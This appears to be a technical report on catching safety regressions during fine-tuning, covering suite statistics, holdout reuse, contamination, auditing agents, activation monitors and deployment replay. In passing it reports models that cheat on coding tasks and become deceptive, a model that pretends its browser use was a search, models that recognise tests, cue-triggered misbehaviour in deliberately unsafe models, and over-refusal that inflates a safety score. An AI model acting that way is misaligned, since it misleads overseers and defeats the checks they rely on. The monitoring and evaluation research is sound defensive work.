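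All 12 sequences ended with a higher flagged rate than the original model's. The average rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. Repeating one order with three training seeds gave final rates with a standard deviation of 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama, so the choice of seed can't explain rises this large. The rates come from an automatic grader that nobody checked against human labels.

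Comparing each model only with its predecessor can miss safety loss from earlier stages. In seven of the 12 sequences, the rate after the last stage was the same as or lower than the rate one stage earlier. A gate that used only this comparison would have passed all seven final models, although they were between 5.8 and 27.9 points worse than the original. In one order, Llama's rate went from 5.8% to 28.7%, then 38.8%, then 24.6%. The final model was almost 19 points worse than the original, despite a 14-point improvement in the last stage.

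The effect of a task also depended on what came before it. Llama's rate rose only to 10.4% when science questions came first in training, but it averaged 47.7% at the end of the two sequences that finished with them. A fine-tuning recipe that passed the safety tests on the original model may therefore do more damage to a later version.

Many of these steps were large enough for an ordinary comparison to detect, and there were only three of them. The experiment shows that losses can persist and accumulate, but not how often a long series of tiny changes produces a large loss.

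### Choosing the luckiest checkpoint

Developers also use suites to choose among checkpoints, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true flagged rate of 5%, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The lowest score will be about 3.1% on average. It would be about 3.8% with five checkpoints and 2.5% with 100. The chosen checkpoint is no safer than the others, and it would score about 5% on new prompts.

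A gate can also fail when a developer tests many checkpoints and selects one that passes. Under the earlier limit of 22 flagged answers out of 440, a checkpoint with a true flag rate of 7% has only a 5.5% chance of passing. If a developer trains and tests 20 such checkpoints and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 68%.

Picking the checkpoint with the best score is still sensible if the checkpoints really differ. On average, the real share of a measured advantage equals the variance of the true rates divided by the variance of the measured scores. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 4 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, that share is 16/17, or 94%. If both standard deviations are 1 point, it is half. To report the chosen checkpoint's safety fairly, the developer needs to test it again on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

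### Fitting the model to the suite

When the candidate models are fixed in advance, a developer can correct for how many are tested. Correction is harder when the developer repeatedly looks at the failures, changes the training data, and runs the suite again, because each new model then depends on earlier results from the same prompts.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used random data to demonstrate the danger of reuse. They created 10,000 training examples and set aside another 10,000 as a holdout set for checking. Each example had 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by a coin flip, so no rule could predict the labels correctly more than half the time.

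In a simulation, an analyst looked for variables that seemed to predict the label in the training set, and kept those that correlated with the label in the same direction in the holdout set. The analyst then combined 500 of them into one prediction rule, which appeared to be over 63% accurate on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%. Each variable had passed the holdout check by chance, and the rule added these chance correlations together.

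The same thing can happen with a safety suite. Suppose a model starts with a flagged rate of 20%, and the developer tries 20 changes to the training data. None affects safety on similar requests in general, but each shifts the rate on the suite's prompts up or down by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the developer keeps only the changes that lower the suite's rate, that rate falls by an average of 0.4 points per attempt. After 20 attempts it is about 12%, while the rate on similar prompts is still 20%. Rerunning the suite would not reveal this gap, because the model does behave better on the suite's prompts.

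A developer can also lower the score by making the model refuse too much. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed examples of safe behaviour, mostly refusals of harmful requests, into each stage of training. This lowered Mistral's average rate on HarmBench to 1.0%, below the original 52.1%, so anyone choosing a recipe by its HarmBench score alone would have preferred this one. But the model also refused 66.4% of a set of difficult harmless requests, up from 13.0%.

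Dwork and colleagues propose a method called Thresholdout that lets people reuse a holdout set safely. It draws on differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics without revealing much about any single record. To use it for safety testing, a developer would have one visible suite and one hidden suite, and a program would compare the model's scores on them. If the scores differed by less than a threshold, the program would return only the visible suite's score. Otherwise, it would return the hidden suite's score with random noise added. It could do this only a fixed number of times before the developer needed a new hidden suite.

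In the random-data experiment, this prevented the false 63% result. However, the researchers used looser settings than their proof requires. To keep the error within 5 points over 20 queries with 95% confidence, their theorem requires more than four million test items, even with a budget of one. The method may still help in practice, but its formal guarantee would not cover a suite of a few hundred prompts.

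### How many prompts repeated testing needs

Another approach limits what the developer learns from each test to a pass or fail, so H tests can produce at most 2ᴴ different histories of results. In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) used this limit to calculate how large a test set must be. Their system automatically tests each new version of a model and alerts the developer when the test set has been used too often and must be replaced.

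If the developer sees a pass or fail result after every test, the required number of examples is:

**n = (H × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)**

Here ε is the largest acceptable error in the score, and δ is the accepted chance that the error in any of the H results will exceed ε. If the developer sees no results while the test set is in use, ln H replaces H × ln 2, which makes the number much smaller.

For 32 tests, an error of 5 points and 99.99% reliability, the formula's numerator is 22.2 + 9.2 = 31.4. Dividing by 2 × 0.05² gives 6,279 examples. The table shows how this number changes with the precision and what the test measures.

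| What the test measures | 5 points, results hidden | 5 points, results shown | 1 point, results hidden | 1 point, results shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model's score | 2,536 | 6,279 | 63,381 | 156,956 |
| Difference between new and old models | 10,696 | 25,668 | 267,385 | 641,684 |

A 440-prompt suite is far smaller than this. If a developer uses it 20 times and wants 95% confidence in the whole series, then by the same formula each score could understate the true rate by up to 14 points if the developer sees the results, or 8 points if the results are hidden. For a single test, the maximum is 6 points.

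These limits are for the worst case, in which a developer reacts to the results in the most damaging way. They don't account for scores varying less when failures are rare. An ordinary team would probably do much better. Renggli and colleagues also show that the number of examples needed falls by about a factor of ten if the two models differ on no more than 10% of them. For 32 tests whose results are shown, with an error of 1 point, it falls to about 67,000.

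They describe an arrangement that allows a smaller test set when models rarely pass. The developer sees every result but replaces the test set after the first pass. Every result before that is a failure, so the developer learns almost nothing from the results, and the test set can be the same size as if they were hidden. Most checkpoints should pass a safety gate, so a developer using one can reverse the rule and replace the suite after the first alarm. In the earlier example, where 5% of changes cause a regression, the suite raises an alarm on about 9% of changes, so each suite would last about 11 changes on average.

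### Safety prompts in the training data

A suite can lose its value even if the developer never tunes a model to it, because its prompts may be in the training data. This is called contamination. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), which introduced the 440-prompt suite, warned of this risk and suggested creating a private version.

Publicly available safety datasets often share sources. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which trains models to refuse with more attention to the user's psychological state, found 37 of the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts in its training data and removed them from the test. An overlap of this size has a limited effect. If the model had learned to refuse all 37 and gave unsafe answers to 9% of the others, its rate of unsafe answers on the full suite would have been 8.2%.

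*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training chat models, found overlaps between its safety tests and three widely used datasets: WildChat, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. A test prompt counted as an overlap if runs of eight consecutive tokens shared with a training prompt covered more than half of it. Removing the matching examples cut the three datasets by 0.7% to 5.4%.

Such checks miss translated or reworded prompts. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a model for detecting harmful requests, reports that the model's training data overlapped with 27.1% of a Russian test set but only 0.07% of an English translation of the same items. On Aegis-2.0, a public safety test, 21.3% of the 1,964 prompts still overlapped after the developers tried to remove duplicates, and 176 matched word for word.

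Contamination may also be hard to see in the scores. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that reworded questions from GPQA, a science test, had entered a model's training data. The developers tracked scores throughout training, but the contamination raised the GPQA score so slowly that it looked like real progress. GPQA measures ability, and a safety score could behave differently.

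Tests on new prompts give more direct evidence, though they rarely separate memorisation from other causes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the best model for detecting harmful requests was 91.0% accurate on public prompts and 33.8% on 145 new ones. The new prompts were also less explicit, which could explain part of the gap.

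A published test prompt can make a model look less safe than rewordings of the same prompt do. The Aithos Foundation's *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots* tested a published scenario that tempts a model to commit insider trading, along with 200 rewordings, running each 100 times. Llama 3 broke the rules in more than 85% of runs with the original prompt but in 1% with much shorter versions. Aithos suspects that the published text itself triggers the behaviour. But rewordings of about the same length as the original also produced more violations than the short versions, so length or detail may be part of the cause, and Aithos leaves the explanation open.

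When a developer compares a model before and after fine-tuning, the effect of contamination depends on which training data contained the test prompts. If the prompts were in the original model's training data, both scores are affected, and the comparison is distorted only if fine-tuning changes memorised refusals more or less than other refusals. If the fine-tuning data contains the prompts together with refusals, only the fine-tuned model's score is inflated, and the suite can show an improvement while the model becomes less safe on similar requests. Developers who add public safety data to protect a model during fine-tuning run this risk most directly.

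### Replacing prompts without losing the comparison

New prompts reduce both problems, but they make it harder to compare new scores with old ones. Adding a private second suite avoids this because the original suite can stay the same. The developer runs the original suite after every change and saves the private one for release candidates. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar division, with one set of safety tests tracked during training and four more added for the final evaluation.

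If the score improves on the usual suite but not on the private one, the developer has probably fitted the model to the usual suite. The two suites need to be similar, or the gap may come from differences in the topics they cover. MLCommons, an industry and academic group, keeps them similar in its AILuminate safety test by drawing both from one pool of prompts. According to its *Robust Assessment Standard*, it generated more than twice as many prompts as it needed and split them into a public practice test and a hidden official test. It lists 12,000 prompts per language for each test.

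Few developers have that many. One with 880 prompts could put them all in a single suite, which would detect changes as small as about 2.1 points in the earlier example, or split them into two halves that would each detect changes of about 3.0 points. A difference between the changes on the two halves would have to be about 4.2 points to be detected, because it combines the noise of both. Splitting the suite is probably worth the loss of precision when the developer often adjusts the training data in response to results. A developer who rarely does so gains more from one larger suite.

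Keeping a suite private is difficult when the model runs on someone else's servers. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, point out that each test run sends the full prompts to the provider, which may log them and train on them. A hosted grader creates the same risk. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that restricted test items can reach a model indirectly, for example when it trains on another model's output. Outsiders also can't check a secret test. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the prompts private while publishing what the test measures, how it does so and the evidence that it works.

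Partial replacement works well for a suite that has to last for years. A developer might replace 110 of the 440 prompts every few months and keep the other 330. Suppose a model scores 6% on the 110 old prompts and 9% on their replacements. Its total score then rises by 0.75 points even though the model hasn't changed. The developer can measure this shift by running the same model on both versions of the suite, then subtract it from later scores.

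Running the original reference model on the new prompts is better still, because every comparison then uses the same prompts for both models. However, a developer may lose access to the reference model when a provider retires it. The 330 shared prompts are then the only direct comparison with the old results, but the developer has also had the most time to fit the model to them. As an example of large overlap, AILuminate's online practice test uses a random half of the full prompt set and closely approximates the official result, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*.

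Limiting what developers see takes the least work, because it requires no new prompts. One person or team can hold the private suite, count how often anyone uses it and report only whether a checkpoint passed. Reading individual answers is the best way to find grader errors, but it also reveals the prompts. The developer can therefore have people outside the training team read the private suite's answers and let the training team read only those from the usual suite. When the private suite has reached its limit, it can become the new development suite, as Renggli and colleagues suggest for old test sets. Unused prompts from the same pool can then replace it.

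## Which other checks find losses that a fixed suite misses?

New prompts similar to those in the suite can show that a developer has fitted a model to the suite, but they test only the kind of behaviour it already covers. To look for other losses, developers can have an AI agent investigate the new checkpoint and its training data, use a monitor to compare the internal activity of the old and new models, replay real conversations, or generate fresh prompts for each checkpoint. Whether a method is worth adding depends on which losses it can find, how often it finds them, how often it raises a false alarm and how much it costs.

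### Agents that audit a fine-tuned model

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an agent to catch customers who use a provider's fine-tuning service to remove a model's safeguards. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4 with software tools. It could read individual training examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, run Python and question the model before and after fine-tuning. It could also run the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues had assembled, either unchanged or adapted to something it had noticed in the data. It then gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

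The researchers tested the agent on eight models they had deliberately made unsafe and five they had fine-tuned on ordinary data, with 20 audits of each. In the attacks, most training examples looked harmless individually, and some of the unsafe models misbehaved only when a prompt contained a particular cue.

| Tools | Attacks detected with no false alarms | Attacks detected at a 1% false-alarm rate |
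|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus the adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| The same, plus data summaries and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The adapted benchmark made the largest difference. The agent could read the training data to work out which cue to try, which isn't possible with a fixed list of prompts.

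The highest detection rate, 56.2%, came with a 1% false-alarm rate, but that 1% is a single alarm in 100 audits of ordinary models, so the true rate could be about 5%. A threshold strict enough to avoid that one alarm would have cut detection to 6.2%. The set of tools that detected 45.3% with no false alarms looks safer.

These rates also apply only to deliberate attacks. Egler and colleagues found that subtle, unintended safety loss from harmless data remained hard to detect. They labeled models by the purpose of the training, so they counted a model fine-tuned on Alpaca as ordinary. In one audit, the agent got that model to answer a disguised harmful request that the original model had refused. Flagging the fine-tuned model would have counted as a false alarm, although a developer checking for accidental damage would have wanted it flagged. The study therefore gives no detection rate for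 accidental safety loss, which is the kind most developers cause.

One harmful answer is weak evidence of a regression, because a capable agent can eventually get one from many ordinary models. The developer still has to measure how often each model gives such answers.

An audit that only examined the training data and questioned both models cost about $1 and took several minutes, while fine-tuning cost $120 on average. Running ten of these audits and having another agent review them raised detection from 5.6% to 49.4% with no false alarms. At the same price per audit, the ten audits and the review would cost at least $11.

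### Signals inside the model

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A developer with access to the weights can run the same prompts through the reference model and the new checkpoint and compare their activations without grading any answers. A harmful change might show up in the activations before it affects the answers.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. After fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code, they looked for features that had become more active. The most influential one, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model's activations produced malicious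 answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations suppressed them.

They then varied the share of bad examples in datasets of 6,000. At 5% bad examples, the feature was already substantially more active, but the model's misalignment score on 44 test questions was still zero. The score rose only when bad examples reached 25% of the health advice data and 75% of the code data.

The internal signal therefore appeared with less bad data than it took to change the behavioural score. This comparison was between separately trained models, not between stages of a single training run. The signal may also have reflected damage that the 44 questions could not reveal. Dubiński and colleagues, for example, got misaligned answers from models trained on similar mixtures when they added a cue to the prompt. In another OpenAI experiment, a model trained to cheat on coding tasks scored zero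 on the same questions, although it had become more deceptive and the feature was more active in it too.

The feature perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones, but the researchers had used some of those models to choose it, so the result is little evidence of how often it would raise false alarms on new models. Wang and colleagues also point out that they already knew what behaviour to look for, and that brief training on narrow data makes a change easier to find.

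Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, measured both kinds of error on datasets they had not used to build their monitor. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, they calculated a direction by taking the average difference between a model's activations under system prompts that encouraged the trait and those under prompts that discouraged it.

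One check ran 115 neutral prompts at every checkpoint and measured how far the model's average activations had moved in each of seven directions. A statistical model fitted to earlier training runs used these seven measurements to predict the rate of misaligned answers. A prediction above 6% raised an alarm.

The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 others (2.0%). But it gave little early warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged 4 before the behavioural test did, 16 at the same checkpoint and 4 afterwards.

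A second experiment compared training on dangerous and sound answers to the same questions. The monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the others. The total distance the activations moved would have been a poor alarm by itself, because in Llama training on the sound answers moved them 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones.

The monitor worked less well outside the conditions in which the researchers had calibrated it. It missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when they used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. On a larger Qwen model, it missed all of them until recalibration reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. Calibration also takes the most work, since it required behavioural scores for 624 checkpoints. Once calibrated, the monitor can replace many runs of the behavioural test, but nobody has shown that it detects kinds of harm that the test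 misses.

Results for weakened refusal after ordinary fine-tuning are less encouraging. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples could raise the rate of unsafe answers from near zero to as much as 85.7%. The researchers measured the refusal and compliance signals at each layer of one model before and after training on Alpaca. The refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but the compliance signal started growing earlier and became stronger. A monitor that checked only for the refusal signal would have missed the problem. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

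In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested another possible signal on publicly available fine-tuned models by measuring how far the direction associated with refusal had turned from its original position. The size of the turn was only weakly related to the models' overall loss of safety and usefulness. In one Qwen model fine-tuned for coding, the direction had barely turned, but the safety score had fallen by 13.5 points. Han and Takahashi don't use the measure as a gate.

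The fine-tuning that a monitor is supposed to check can also make the monitor less accurate. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models to recognise content such as harmful requests and personal information, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of the models. In 43% of cases, LoRA fine-tuning reduced a probe's accuracy by at least 0.05, measured as the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Realigning the new activations with the old ones, which needs no labelled examples, repaired all 111 damaged cases in a follow-up test. A developer who relies on a probe should therefore recheck it after each fine-tuning run, as with a grader.

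### Replaying real conversations

A developer can test a model on what users really ask by having it respond to past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed their data to be used this way. They removed identifying details and the old model's last answer, then had a new model write its own. A grader checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about tool use. After release, the researchers compared the rates of misbehaviour they had forecast with the rates in real use.

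OpenAI's "challenging prompts" are requests on which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases where both these prompts and replayed conversations produced a forecast, and the real failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replayed conversations predicted the right direction in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). This suggests that a suite of difficult prompts can be a poor guide to whether users will see more or fewer failures.

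The forecasts of exact rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The largest error was for a behavior in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the test software and the real product. Even so, a later check found that replaying conversations would have revealed this fault in GPT-5.1 before its release, when nobody was yet looking for it.

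Replay also largely avoids the problem of models recognising a test. A detector classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. It classified at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests as tests.

Replaying ordinary conversations is an inefficient way to test refusals. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful request, and fine-tuning raises the rate of unsafe answers to such requests from 5% to 20%. Replaying 10,000 conversations would produce only 1.5 more unsafe answers on average, while a suite of 440 harmful requests would produce 66 more. Replay is better suited to finding faults that appear in everyday use, such as sycophancy.

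A small team may have too few users to supply the conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. They replayed about 100,000 conversations, which gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is 0.003%. With 500 conversations, the rate would have to be 0.6% for the same chance.

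Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That makes WildChat a weak test for regressions, especially since the comparisons were between different releases of GPT-5, which probably differ more than a model and its fine-tuned version. Sheahan and Carroll also found much larger errors for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

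### New prompts for each checkpoint

Developers can also have a language model write the tests. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses a developer's description of a behaviour to generate scenarios that might provoke it, then measures how often and how severely it occurs. According to Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess*, Anthropic found that Bloom could distinguish nine of ten models deliberately prompted to have quirks from ordinary models. In the tenth case, the ordinary model showed the behaviour about as often as the prompted one. These differences were large, so the result doesn't establish how often Bloom would detect a small loss or raise a false alarm.

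Petri, another tool from Anthropic, is more open-ended. One model simulates a situation over several turns, and another scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. But the simulated situations can look artificial. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) compared Petri's coding transcripts with real ones. The simulated transcript was judged more realistic only 4.6% of the time, or 32.8% when Petri had access to real system prompts, tools and code. How often models cheated did not change significantly.

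Changing the prompts widens coverage because each run can reach situations that earlier runs missed. It also makes scores harder to compare over time, because a higher score may only mean that the new prompts were harder. For example, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, so averages over the new and old collections aren't directly comparable. According to Anthropic, Bloom's scenarios differ on every run, but the behaviour it measures stays the same.

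Giving the new prompts to both models keeps each comparison fair, as with a partly replaced suite, but it doubles the number of answers. The measured rise can still depend on the mix of prompts, as in the earlier Portuguese example.

Searching for failures in only the new checkpoint creates a bias against it. Suppose the new checkpoint and the reference model both give unsafe answers half the time on the same 100 of 1,000 prompts and never on the rest. A search finds about 50 failures in the new checkpoint. If the developer gives those 50 prompts to the reference model, it fails on only about 25, so the new checkpoint looks twice as unsafe. Running the 50 prompts again on both models removes this false difference. But if fine-tuning has made answers to some prompts safer and answers to others less safe, the developer also has to search for failures in both models with equal effort.

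### Dividing 20,000 graded answers

Suppose a small team makes 20 training changes in three months and can afford to grade 20,000 answers. It could divide them like this:

| Check | When | Graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| 440-prompt suite on the reference model | Four runs at the start | 1,760 |
| The same suite on the new checkpoint | After each of 20 changes | 8,800 |
| 440 similar new prompts, both models | After an alarm, about twice | 1,760 |
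| 500 real conversations, both models | After every fifth change | 4,000 |
| 250 newly generated prompts, both models | After every fifth change | 2,000 |
| Reserve | After a confirmed alarm | 1,680 |

The suite runs on every change because it is good at detecting weakened refusal, the most common loss. Running it four times on the reference model reduces an error shared by all 20 comparisons. If 5% of changes cause a regression, and the suite has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the team should expect 1.75 alarms across the 20 comparisons and, after a second test on new prompts, about 0.7 confirmed alarms. The reserve covers one extra round of the wider checks, to find out whether a confirmed loss extends beyond refusals.

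Testing on real conversations can reveal faults in everyday use. Suppose fine-tuning makes the model harmfully sycophantic in 3% of ordinary conversations. A suite of harmful requests could not find this. In 500 conversations, about 15 answers would turn unsafe. McNemar's test needs only six to detect a loss if none turns safe, so one round would detect it more than 99% of the time. On average, that round would come two model changes after the damage.

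If the model became sycophantic in only 1% of conversations, one round of testing would detect it 38% of the time. Four rounds, each with different conversations, would have an 86% chance of detecting it at least once, provided the loss was there from the first round.

The generated prompts can cover languages the suite leaves out or imitate the latest training data. With 250 prompts, the team could reliably detect only a rise of at least about 5.5 points if 10% of the labels changed. The eight planned comparisons in the wider checks would produce at least one false alarm in up to 18% of three-month periods.

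If the team used its whole budget on the fixed suite instead, it could run 833 prompts. The smallest detectable change would fall from about 3 points to just over 2, but the suite would still miss the sycophancy.

The team would need a separate budget for auditing agents. At $1 each, 20 audits would cost $20, which is reasonable if the training data come from outsiders. An activation monitor like the one Nghiem and colleagues built is a poor fit for this team because calibrating it on 624 checkpoints, with just 100 graded answers each, would take 62,400 answers, three times the team's whole answer budget.

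The $1 price and the 624 checkpoints come from published experiments. These inputs are assumptions: the budget, the number of changes, the share that cause harm, the suite's error rates, the size and timing of each check, the amounts of sycophancy, the share of labels that change, and the 100 answers per calibration checkpoint. The detection rates for sycophancy are also based on the assumptions that the grader makes no mistakes and that no answers turn from unsafe to safe.
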